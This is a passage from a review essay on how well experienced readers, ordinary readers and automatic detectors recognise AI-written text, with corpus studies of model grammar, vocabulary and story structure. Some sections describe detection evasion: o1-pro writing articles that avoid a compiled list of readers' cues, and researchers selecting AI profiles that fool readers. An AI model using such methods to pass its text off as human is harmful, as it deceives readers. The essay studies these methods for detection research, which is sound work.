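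The choice of articles probably helped the readers. Professional journalists and editors had produced the human articles, while the models had to invent interviews and quotations from little more than a headline. An attentive reader could also have recognised two articles about the same odd subject, even without their titles, and compared them, which is easier than judging each alone. The ordinary readers had the same opportunity but gained little from it.

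Russell and colleagues also ran a small pilot with short stories from the online forum Reddit. The four ordinary readers recognised 62.5% of the AI stories, and the published averages imply that the one experienced reader recognised about 97%. Most of the differences between the human and AI stories were superficial. Forum users wrote in capitals and shortened "you" to "u", which the researchers had not asked the model to do.

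### A wider test in nine languages

The closest independent test is evidence that skilled readers exist, and it also shows where they struggle. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) recruited 19 language-technology students and researchers who all had experience with AI text. These readers averaged 87.6% accuracy on about 9,000 examples in their native languages, with machine text from models such as GPT-4o. Five readers of Chinese answers to online questions each scored 99 or 100%.

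Most of the tasks asked readers to pick the human text from a pair, and some readers saw labelled examples beforehand. Pairs are easier than single texts because the reader can compare two impressions. An unbiased reader's sensitivity on pairs is d′ = √2 × z(accuracy), so a reader who is right 88% of the time on pairs would be right about 80% of the time on single texts. In many of the tests, only one person judged all the texts, so a low score could be due to either the reader or the texts.

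Some experienced readers scored barely above chance. One got 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts, and another got 50.1% on single tweets in Arabic dialects. For Levantine Arabic, the second reader labelled 31% of the human tweets as AI but only 15% of GPT-4o's. Like the ordinary readers of ChatGPT's poems, this reader judged the machine's writing to be human more often than people's writing. The tweets may have been hard to judge because they were short. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contain so much of it.

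Larger models were not necessarily harder to detect. The same Italian reader identified 88% of news texts correctly when the alternative came from a small model adapted to Italian, 99.7% when it came from the much larger Llama 3 405B, and 100% when it came from GPT-4o. If models simply became more human-like as they improved, we would expect accuracy to fall.

### Learning from feedback

If experience makes people better at detecting machine-written text, training should too. Clark's readers gained little from their short lessons, but they did not get a correction after each answer. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested training with such corrections on 254 Czech speakers.

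Each participant judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, one passage was the author's own continuation of a text, and the other was written by GPT-4o, which had received the preceding 500 words and an instruction to match their style. A randomly chosen group learned the right answer after every pair, and the rest saw only their final result. Accuracy was 65.1% with feedback (d′ = 0.55) and 55.4% without (d′ = 0.19).

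The group without feedback did not improve over the session. In the feedback group, the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair. If that trend was steady, accuracy reached roughly 75% by the end, though the measurements varied a lot from pair to pair.

Feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting a mistaken belief. Participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, a mistake much like that of the poetry readers. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times higher when the human passage was the one they found easier, compared with 3.4 times higher with feedback. Some people in the group without feedback were consistently wrong, presumably because nothing prompted them to give up a bad strategy. The group without feedback was also least accurate at the highest level of confidence, where fewer than half its answers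 were right. With feedback, confident answers were more often right.

Milička and colleagues also asked participants how often they worked with AI, and found that frequency of use did not predict accuracy in either group. This is evidence against the idea that any exposure to chatbots improves detection. It conflicts less directly with Russell's results, because the question covered all uses of AI, not just writing and editing. Milička's passages were also much shorter than Russell's articles, and a model continuing a person's story in that person's style may produce fewer of its usual patterns than one writing an article from scratch.

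An older experiment found that showing people the right answer does not always teach them to detect machine text. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) turned detection into a game for students on a university course in artificial intelligence. Each ten-sentence passage began with human text and usually switched to machine text. Players read one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The machine text came from GPT-2 and CTRL, 2019 models that made many more obvious errors than later chatbots.

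All players saw the true boundary after each round. Players in one section of the course received a fixed reward for half an hour of play, and their scores did not improve (ρ = −0.06, where ρ measures correlation from −1 to 1). Scores improved in the other section (ρ = 0.42), where players earned course credit according to their scores and received a detailed guide to the errors that models make. The experiment cannot separate the guide's effect from the incentive's, and the two sections may have differed in other ways. In an exit survey, though, having read the guide predicted a player's score better than any other answer.

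Some of the poor results in detection experiments may come from readers who were not paying much attention. As a check, Dugan and colleagues included rounds in which the passage switched to an unrelated human news article, which they expected everyone to notice. Players averaged only 2.75 out of 5 points in these rounds, compared with 2.08 overall. Inattention is a less likely explanation for the results of Russell's ordinary readers, who had to justify every answer in writing.

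Judging more texts does little by itself to improve detection. In *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues collected about 43 judgements from each of 214 people across ten genres. Accuracy was around 59%, and the learning effect was only 0.1 to 0.2%.

Czech readers reached a d′ of about 0.5 after feedback on seventeen pairs of texts, far below the 3.2 of Russell's experienced readers. Years of editing model output might explain the gap, but so might talent, longer texts or easier comparisons. Training ordinary readers for several weeks and testing them on full articles would help distinguish these explanations.

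### Comparison with automatic detectors

Russell and colleagues ran several automatic detectors on the same articles. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial classifiers, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are open-source programs that use language models to measure how probable the words are. The table converts the published rates for Experiments 1 to 4 into numbers of articles.

| Judge | AI articles missed, of 120 | Human articles flagged, of 120 |
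|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 1 | 0 |
| Pangram | 0 | 1 |
| Most accurate single reader | 2 | 3 |
| GPTZero | 8 | 0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 18 | 2 |
| Binoculars, less cautious setting | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 15 | 9 |
| Least accurate single reader | 31 | 2 |

The paper's claim that people outperform most detectors is true of the five readers together. Only one reader individually made fewer mistakes than GPTZero, and none matched Pangram. The readers did better than the open-source detectors on paraphrased articles. Paraphrasing cut Binoculars' true positive rate from 100% to 60% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 100% to 57%, while the readers' average rose slightly.

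Later tests of detectors are much larger. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) used 1,992 human passages, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and matching passages by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. At a fixed threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. About half the human passages came from novels published before 2000, and old-fashioned prose may have made some of them easy to classify, but Pangram did nearly as well on news and blogs.

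Detectors also become outdated, like the reader who could not recognise o1-pro. An open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written at the same threshold. Jabarian and Imas also used a commercial tool to rewrite the AI passages to sound human. GPTZero missed around half or more of these in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones.

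Software has an even clearer advantage in cost. Russell and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per judgement, so a majority vote of five cost about $14 per article. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's cost at 2.3 cents per AI passage caught. Russell and colleagues argued that people were still worth paying in high-stakes cases because they could explain their verdicts, which most detectors could not.

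That advantage has since shrunk. In 2025, GPT-4o was a poor detector when Russell and colleagues simply asked it who had written an article, especially if o1-pro had written it. In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text* that the best general-purpose models now match Pangram when given a simple prompt, and also explain their answers. The team includes all three researchers behind the 2025 experiments, and one member works for Pangram's maker.

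The test used about 36,000 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the current version of Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. A human test would need thousands of articles to establish such a low false positive rate. The models did less well when AI had rewritten or polished a person's draft. On a smaller sample, the leading models recognised AI prose in 77 to 81% of such cases, though some of the edits had changed very few words.

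### Text from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of experienced readers on models released in 2026. The most recent evidence on Russell's readers concerns o1-pro, from late 2024, and Wang's readers judged models of roughly the same generation. The urologists read abstracts by 2026 models but were not chosen for their experience with AI writing.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), human raters looked for AI-written answers in an online survey and suspected 17.9% of the responses. Automatic checks also flagged 80% of the participants the raters suspected. The published counts imply that the raters suspected 30 participants and the checks flagged 35, with 24 in common. Nobody knows for certain who wrote the answers, so these figures measure agreement between the raters and the checks, not accuracy. The paper attributes the raters' apparent success to participants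 making little effort to hide their use of AI.

Each company's newer models still have recognisable habits that a reader could, in principle, notice. Desai and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces, without giving it a list of candidates. It was right 99.8% of the time for texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. We cannot tell from this result how many of those habits an experienced reader would catch, because software can use regularities that people overlook, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

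## What readers say they notice, and whether it is what they use

Readers may respond to regularities they cannot name and cite others that had no influence on them. Russell and colleagues had their five experienced readers write a paragraph explaining each verdict on 300 articles, for a total of 1,500 explanations. Two of the researchers drew up categories from a sample of 25 explanations, and GPT-4o sorted all 1,500 into them. Each explanation fell into 2.6 categories on average. The table shows the six most common categories, and its percentages include explanations of both verdicts, whether right or wrong.

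| Category | Share of explanations | Examples of what readers pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | "Crucial" and "testament" in AI articles; "chunky" and "musky" as words for food in a human one |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only... but also" and lists of exactly three things in AI articles; short, choppy sentences in human ones |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar in AI articles; a mixture of dashes, brackets and short clauses in a human one |
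| Originality | 23.7% | A failed joke by o1-pro about penguins that "stand on their own flippers" |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Experts who all talk alike, in the same style as the article around them |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explaining and irrelevant detail in AI articles |

Other explanations mentioned cheerful endings that summed up the whole article (13.1%) or factual mistakes (7.2%). One reader caught GPT-4o describing the "quad axel", a skating jump, as another name for the backflip. Only 2.6% of explanations contained a reason that fitted no category, often a bare intuition. One such reader found an article "slightly artificial" but could see no clear clues. The 2.6% figure probably understates how much readers relied on intuition. The instructions allowed them to mention it, but people who have to write a paragraph will usually find something more definite to say.

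Ordinary readers looked at many of the same things but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while experienced readers knew which words the models overused. They expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which caused many false alarms because the human texts were news and magazine articles. Experienced readers sometimes made a similar mistake. When they wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

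### Cues that mislead ordinary readers

Readers can only report the cues they think they use. To find out which cues they do use, researchers can measure features of the texts and check which ones predict the readers' verdicts. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) did this with online profiles in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, which reports six experiments with 4,600 participants. In the three main experiments, people read short self-descriptions for Airbnb hosts, dating-site users and freelancers looking for work. Half were real, and GPT-2 or GPT-3 had written the rest after further training on tens of thousands of real profiles.

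Accuracy was close to chance. Neither a bonus for good performance in the dating experiment nor learning the right answer after every profile in the freelancer experiment improved it. People's judgements still agreed slightly more often than random guesses would (Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, meaning two people gave the same profile the same verdict about 54% of the time instead of 50%). Since this agreement did not make them more accurate, they must have shared some wrong ideas.

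Halfway through, participants explained one of their verdicts. In a sample of 800 explanations, 40% referred to content, 28% to grammar and 24% to tone. Participants disagreed about errors, which 7% of the explanations cited as a sign of AI and 5% as a sign of a human author. Because people's reports of their own thinking can be misleading, Jakesch's team used the explanations only as a source of ideas. They computed about 180 features of the profiles and had 1,300 other people label any nonsense, repetition or grammatical mistakes. They then used the 15 most promising features in two statistical models, one to predict which profiles readers took to be AI-written and the other to predict which ones actually were.

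| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | A person | A person |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words | AI | A person |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions | A person | AI |
| First-person pronouns | A person | Neither |
| Words about family | A person | Neither |
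| Focus on the past | A person | Neither |

Readers also gave the good cues too little weight. Repetitive profiles had 47% higher odds of being written by AI, but only 8% higher odds of being called AI by readers. Jakesch and colleagues tried a rule that labelled a profile as AI if at least one in three labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who judged the source directly. People could therefore see useful evidence when asked about it, but used it poorly when deciding who had written the profile.

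Mistakes that people share are also easy to exploit. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether readers would take a profile to be human, had the same language models write many new profiles, and kept the top-scoring 20%. In three further experiments, people judged these selected profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real profiles and 51.6% for unselected AI profiles. The effect was largest for selected freelancer profiles, which people judged to be human 71% of the time. One of these introduces a mother of three and grandmother of two who loves to tell stories. It is full of first-person pronouns and family words, which readers took as signs of a human author although they were no evidence of one.

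Between the two sets of experiments, the researchers learned which of the models' outputs people would believe, but the models did not get better at writing. This is a good reason not to treat the share of readers a model fools as a measure of its general ability.

### Common beliefs about AI style in 2026

Current models write very differently from the GPT-3 that imitated dating profiles, and people have since had years to form opinions about AI writing. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 keen readers of fiction to compare two English translations of the opening of a recent French, Polish or Japanese novel. One was the published translation, and the other came from an automated process in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 drafted, reviewed and revised the text. Each opening was about 8,000 words long, and two people read both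 versions for each of the 15 novels.

After reading both translations, readers correctly picked out the machine translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, which is compatible with guessing. People who often used AI did no better than the others. Of 20 guesses that readers were very or extremely confident about, eight were wrong.

Readers guessed right more often when they gave some reasons than others. Ten explanations relied on what Ferstler and colleagues call folk theories, such as the beliefs that AI overuses em-dashes and avoids swearing, and five of those guesses were right. Seven explanations mentioned voice or emotional tone, and only two of those guesses were right. In the other five, readers criticized the human translation with comments such as "flat" and "mechanical", and took it for the machine's. Guesses based on more concrete observations were right somewhat more often, in six of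 the nine cases where readers cited overly literal phrasing and seven of the eleven where they cited awkward sentences or bad grammar. These numbers are too small to rank the cues reliably, but they don't support the idea that readers can feel a lack of human warmth in a machine's prose.

Readers may have based many of their guesses on which version they liked. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they believed the translation they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine's. The readers of ChatGPT's poems made the same inference. If a reader decides that a machine wrote a passage because they dislike it, they may well call it flat when they have to explain their guess.

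The translation task also removed some of the best evidence. A model writing an article from a headline has to invent experts, quotations and an ending, and Russell's readers found many of their cues in these inventions. A translator takes them from the original. The belief about swearing fails for the same reason, because a model translating a novel can take the swearing from the original too.

When the machine translations had more obvious faults, readers could find and describe them. In a small follow-up, five native speakers read translations of two of the same novels into Spanish, French, Polish or Japanese, and four identified the machine's version. One machine translation into Polish used a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles" where the human translator used the ordinary word for an obituary.

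### Recognition without description

Psychologists have long known that people can learn a pattern without being able to state it. In *Implicit learning of artificial grammars* (1967), Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that looked random but followed rules about which letters could come next. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed the rules. People did this well above chance but could say little about the rules.

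An editor who reads model output every day is in a similar position. The text has regularities, but nobody states the rules. The editor may then find a new text familiar before knowing why.

Later experiments complicated this account. In 1984 Don Dulany, Richard Carlson and Gerald Dewey asked people to mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable. The marks were accurate enough to explain how well people had sorted the strings. So people may know which fragments look wrong even if they cannot state a general rule. If readers of AI text are similar, the passages they highlight may show what they responded to better than the paragraphs they write afterwards. Russell and colleagues collected both, but their percentages come from the paragraphs.

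People can also be sincere but wrong when they explain their judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their own studies, in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who are asked for their reasons often supply a plausible theory, much as an outside observer would. The widely shared belief that em-dashes are a sign of machine-written text is such a theory, and a reader may cite it whether or not the dashes affected the verdict.

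Intuition can still be useful. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the successful intuitions of firefighters and other professionals, looked for where they agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains regular, valid cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Confidence does not help to identify good intuitions, because people can feel just as sure without any skill.

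Experienced readers who edit model output plausibly meet both conditions. They know where the text came from, so each document serves as a labelled example. Most people who suspect a model wrote an online review never find out whether they were right. The experiments with feedback loosely fit this account. Feedback helped the Czech readers in Milička's study with passages by GPT-4o, but it did not help the participants who read freelancer profiles. Those participants saw only 12 profiles each, so they had little practice, and the model was trained specifically to imitate such profiles, so the cues were weak.

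### What happens when a model avoids the named cues

If readers depend on the cues they name, removing those cues from machine-written text should make them fail to recognize it. Russell's fifth experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers paid each of the five experienced readers $45 for a list of the signs they looked for, and combined the lists into a guide. They gave o1-pro the guide and examples of human and AI articles, and had it write 30 new articles that avoided those signs. The table compares the readers' results on these articles with their results on articles o1-pro had written without this help. Each set also contained 30 human articles.

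| Reader | AI articles caught, ordinary o1-pro | AI articles caught, o1-pro avoiding cues | Human articles flagged, first and second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 29 | 27 | 2 and 7 |
| Reader 2 | 27 | 26 | 3 and 3 |
| Reader 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Reader 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Reader 5 | 28 | 28 | 0 and 0 |
| Majority vote | 29 | 30 | 0 and 0 |

The majority vote was right about all 60 articles, even though Reader 3 took every AI article to be human. At least three of the other four readers therefore had to recognise each AI article. If those four had made mistakes independently, at the rates in the table, the majority would have been right about all 30 AI articles a little under half the time. The perfect score was therefore partly luck, although without it the group would probably have made only one or two mistakes. The task had also become harder in ways that don't show in the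 majority vote. Reader 1 wrongly flagged seven human articles, up from two, and the readers gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating.

The readers may have succeeded because o1-pro did not fully remove the cues. They still mentioned vocabulary in 42% of their explanations for correctly identified AI articles, down from 57% for o1-pro's ordinary articles. Some attempts to avoid the old signs created new ones. The model replaced its stock names with more varied ones, often those of real people, but gave them titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists did. In trying to use fresh vocabulary, it described wheat that "stores" a lineage. In an earlier experiment, readers mentioned vocabulary in 70% of their explanations for GPT-4o's original articles and 88% for the paraphrased ones, perhaps because GPT-4o did the paraphrasing and added more of the words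 it overuses.

Another explanation is that the readers also used cues they had not managed to list. Some indirect evidence comes from Russell and colleagues, who gave the same guide to GPT-4o and asked it to act as a detector. With the guide, it caught 24 of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles, up from 17 without it. But when o1-pro was avoiding the listed cues, GPT-4o caught only one article with the guide and two without it, while four of the five people whose knowledge went into the guide caught at least 26. The experiment cannot show whether some of their knowledge was missing from the guide or GPT-4o applied it badly.

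Reader 3 provides the best evidence that a cue readers name can drive their verdicts. This reader never mentioned formality when explaining verdicts in the experiments with Claude and with paraphrased articles, but mentioned it in 67% of explanations when o1-pro wrote informally, and in 83% when o1-pro also avoided the listed cues. The reader took informality as a sign of a human author, so in this case the stated reason predicts the mistakes.

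### A preference without a measured difference

A small experiment appears to show the opposite case, in which readers respond to something nobody can measure. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a Claude chatbot available to help. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Another 251 people then compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had access to AI. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

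Tabach compared the two groups' texts on features such as variety of vocabulary, sentence length, pronouns and contractions, and on how much of the chatbot's wording each text contained. The groups' texts were similar on these measures, and Tabach concluded that the judges were responding to something else.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. One of the warned writers never sent the chatbot a message, and judges chose this person's two pieces in 75% of the comparisons that included them. Without those two pieces, the overall figure falls from 54.1% to 52.1%. Across the remaining 1,821 comparisons, that preference has a p-value of about 0.07, even if every judgement is treated as independent.

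The judgements were not independent, as Tabach acknowledges. Each of the 41 pieces appeared in roughly a hundred comparisons. Pieces won between 30% and 76% of their comparisons, so a few unusually convincing writers who happened to be in the warned group could have produced the whole difference. A proper analysis would treat the writers as the sample, and there were only 21 of them.

The lack of a measured difference is weak evidence too. Tabach compared the groups by looking at plots, because the sample was too small for statistical tests. According to the paper, the writer who used no AI also used frequent contractions, personal phrasing and sentences of varied length. Tabach measured features close to all of these, so the judges may have responded to ordinary features that the group averages concealed. Most judges read only a 150-word preview before deciding, so these features must have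 been visible early in the text.

### How cues go out of date

A cue is useful only as long as human and machine writing differ in that respect. Contractions have been an unreliable cue. In the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied, they were slightly more common in AI text. Russell's readers reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely used them in articles, but that o1-pro used them often. Treating contractions as a sign of a human author would therefore have worked only for the GPT-4o and Claude articles. Grammatical mistakes were more reliable and pointed to a human author in both studies, although most of the people judging the profiles believed the reverse or ignored them.

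Some of these changes come from new models, and others from a different task or instruction. GPT-3 imitated informal profiles because the researchers had trained it on them. A chatbot writing a newspaper article has no such examples unless the user supplies them. A list of signs should therefore specify the model and kind of writing it describes, which popular lists seldom do.

AI systems can also apply cues inconsistently when they explain their verdicts. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models, released between 2023 and 2026, judge texts written by people and by one another. The models often associated generic, highly structured writing with AI, but cited coherence as evidence of both human and AI authorship. Specific details sometimes led them to mistake an AI text for a human one. The newest models' texts were generally harder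 to recognise. The 15 judges' average accuracy was 80% on the set with texts by Llama 3.3, from 2024, and 73% on the set with texts by Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still averaged 99% across all the sets, so newer text can still be recognised. However, the reasons a detector gives may not identify the differences that remain.

Readers' interpretation of a cue can reverse quickly, as it did with dashes. In the 2025 study of experienced readers, dashes counted as a sign of a human author. Drawing on the readers' explanations, the researchers wrote in their description of the grammar category that AI text avoids dashes and ellipses. A year later, participants in the translation study described em-dashes as "a classic sign of AI". One reader preferred the human translation but mistook it for the machine's because of its dashes.

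The earlier belief may already have been doubtful when the experienced readers held it. Only one machine-written article fooled a majority of them, three of the five. That article, by o1-pro, is about the search for a ninth planet. It contains more than ten dashes and the sentence "This isn't just another telescope—it's a new way of doing astronomy", a construction that at least one reader had noticed in o1-pro's other articles.

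The models' punctuation may have changed between the two studies, or people may have heard more about it. Readers' comments are not enough to determine which. To find out, researchers would need to count the dashes in comparable human and machine texts of known date.

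## Corpus measurements of vocabulary, grammar and story structure

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had GPT-4o, one of the models that Russell's experienced readers judged, write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles. It used very few em-dashes or semicolons, though journalists often use both. So in 2025 readers had good reason to treat dashes in a news article as a sign of a human author, at least if the alternative was GPT-4o. People who called dashes a sign of AI a year later may have had other models or other kinds of writing in mind.

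In most studies of this kind, researchers collect human texts and have a model write counterparts on the same subject and in the same genre. A program counts features in both sets. Researchers then train a classifier on some of the texts, test it on the rest, and check which features it relied on. The classifier's accuracy measures how well the features distinguish the human texts from the model's.

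### Grammar and vocabulary in matched texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, drawn from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. A model was given the first passage and asked to continue it for 500 words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers then compared the continuation with the second human passage. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and both the base and post-trained versions of two sizes of Llama 3. The main analysis uses the 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable answer.

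The researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare kinds of speech and writing. The table shows five of them, with invented examples.

| Construction | Without it | With it | GPT-4o's rate, relative to human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | The mayor opened the bridge and thanked the engineers. | The mayor opened the bridge, thanking the engineers. | 5.3 times |
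| "That" clause as subject | It surprised nobody that the bridge opened late. | That the bridge opened late surprised nobody. | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation, a noun made from a verb or adjective | The town developed quickly after workers renovated the station. | The renovation of the station led to the rapid development of the town. | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination, which joins words of the same kind | The mayor spoke with warmth. | The mayor spoke with warmth and conviction. | 1.9 times |
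| Passive without an agent | Workers closed the bridge in May. | The bridge was closed in May. | About half |

All the post-trained models used participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often as the human writers and nominalisations about 1.5 to 2 times as often, while the base versions of Llama were much closer to human rates. Both constructions pack more information into a sentence, which makes the prose dense and formal. The post-trained models wrote this way even when continuing informal speech.

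Differences in single words were much larger. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. Reinhart and colleagues point out that many of these words would be unremarkable in a novel, but the models used them in every genre. A few of the overused words have simpler explanations, such as Llama's "continuation", which it overused because it sometimes introduced its text as a continuation.

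The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It attributed each passage to the human author or one of the six models, and was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of the models' passages as human and 9.8% of the human passages as a model's. That corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0, close to the 3.2 that Russell's experienced readers reached on GPT-4o's articles. The comparison is rough because the texts were different, but 66 counts per passage evidently contain enough information to perform at about that level.

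### Other genres and newer models

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from 2024 and 2025. Unlike Reinhart's models, which had a human passage to imitate, these were given only a description of what to write, such as the title and abstract of a research paper. The study covered five registers, or varieties of language suited to a situation: conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, stories from a Reddit forum and BBC news.

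The researchers combined 67 of Biber's features into a single distance between two collections of texts, the maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero only if the features and their combinations have the same distribution in both collections. Two random samples of human texts will differ slightly, so the researchers first measured the distance between such samples, which rarely exceeded 0.0025. Every model's texts were farther than this from the human texts in every register.

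The models sampled words from the full probability distribution, without truncation or a lower temperature, so the removal of unlikely words cannot explain the gap. Participial clauses and nominalisations were again more frequent than in human writing for every model and register, except in stories by the two Qwen models. The model closest to human writing differed by register, and the larger models were not consistently closer. In four of the five registers, the models' texts varied less than the human ones.

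The question in one writing prompt was how a Jeep had ended up in the narrator's rooftop office. The human author began with a roommate's leftover pizza. Gemma 12B and Llama 70B opened by repeating the question, and Qwen 32B's and Llama 70B's narrators rubbed their temples. All three models, but not the human author, used participial clauses in their openings.

Gude and colleagues used their news paragraphs to compare two generations of models. The older ones date from 2023 or earlier. The paper calls the newer ones 2025 models, but they are GPT-4o and open models from 2024. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, identified each construction, and the Shannon index measured how varied the constructions were:

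H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of construction i. With four equally common constructions, H is 1.39. If one of them accounts for 85% of uses and the others for 5% each, H falls to 0.59.

Journalists used the most varied constructions, and the newer models used the least varied. The older models had used a wider variety of "lexical types" than the journalists, but the newer models used less variety. Lexical types are detailed grammatical classes of words, such as verbs that take a particular kind of object, so their variety does not directly measure the size of a model's vocabulary. The newer models had also almost stopped writing short sentences. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up 32% of the sentences in the 2025 newspaper paragraphs, but only 1 to 4% of the newer models' sentences.

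This does not prove that models become less varied with each generation, because the older ones were base models that continued a text, while the newer ones were assistants told to write a paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. The share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4% between two versions of Mistral 7B, so model size cannot explain the drop. Post-training and the prompt changed together, so either could be the cause.

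*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) covers the latest models. It compares human texts with chats, programming sessions and student-style essays from nine leading or nearly leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. All nine models more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". They also used rare word pairs more often than the human texts did, and most stacked more nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator".

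To separate wording from content, the researchers machine-translated the texts into Japanese and back, which mostly preserves the meaning but replaces the wording. The unusual constructions became less common, so the same content could have been written more plainly. Machine translation tends to make any text plainer, but the output of the small Llama models changed little, so translation alone probably does not explain the drop.

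These results reverse one of Jakesch's findings. When the AI profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, unusual word pairs were a sign of a human author, but readers took them as a sign of AI. By 2026 the readers' belief had become correct for the leading models, at least in comparison with these human texts. That may not last, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, although only eight of the differences were clear.

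### Repeated phrases

A model can use many rare word pairs and still rely on stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million tokens of text from various models with the same amount of human text. In the models' text, 69% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89% in the human text. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the human text. The human texts were selected at random rather than written in response to the same prompts, so some of the repetition may come from the prompts.

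Massaro also compares a book-length memoir that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 with *The Education of Henry Adams*. ChatGPT used "as an AI" 110 times in about 31,000 words. In an extract of similar length, Adams's most frequent three-word phrase, "he could not", appeared 22 times. The comparison is loose, because a chatbot narrating its own life has an obvious reason to write "as an AI", and Adams is a demanding standard for any writer.

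Models often begin stories the same way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that a typical model's most common four-word opening accounts for 2.7 to 4.4% of its openings, compared with 22% for the most repetitive model. Names and settings recur too. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found that 88% of 20,000 generated stories contained at least one of 11 words.

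### Story structure

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier experiments with experienced readers, looked for differences above the level of the sentence. The study started with 10,272 published short stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated a writing prompt from each one, and five models wrote new stories from the prompts: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The collection contains about 61,600 stories, averaging 4,753 words.

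GPT-5.1 proposed the features, in the form of questions whose answers might distinguish the stories' authors. It first reduced 600 of the stories to outlines of their plots, characters, settings and so on, then compared the outlines of stories written from the same prompt. Removing near-duplicates left 304 questions, such as whether the narrator comments on the story's themes. Gemini 3 Flash then answered them for every story. Two people checked a sample of 240 answers. Their average agreement with Gemini (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was higher than their agreement with each other (0.74).

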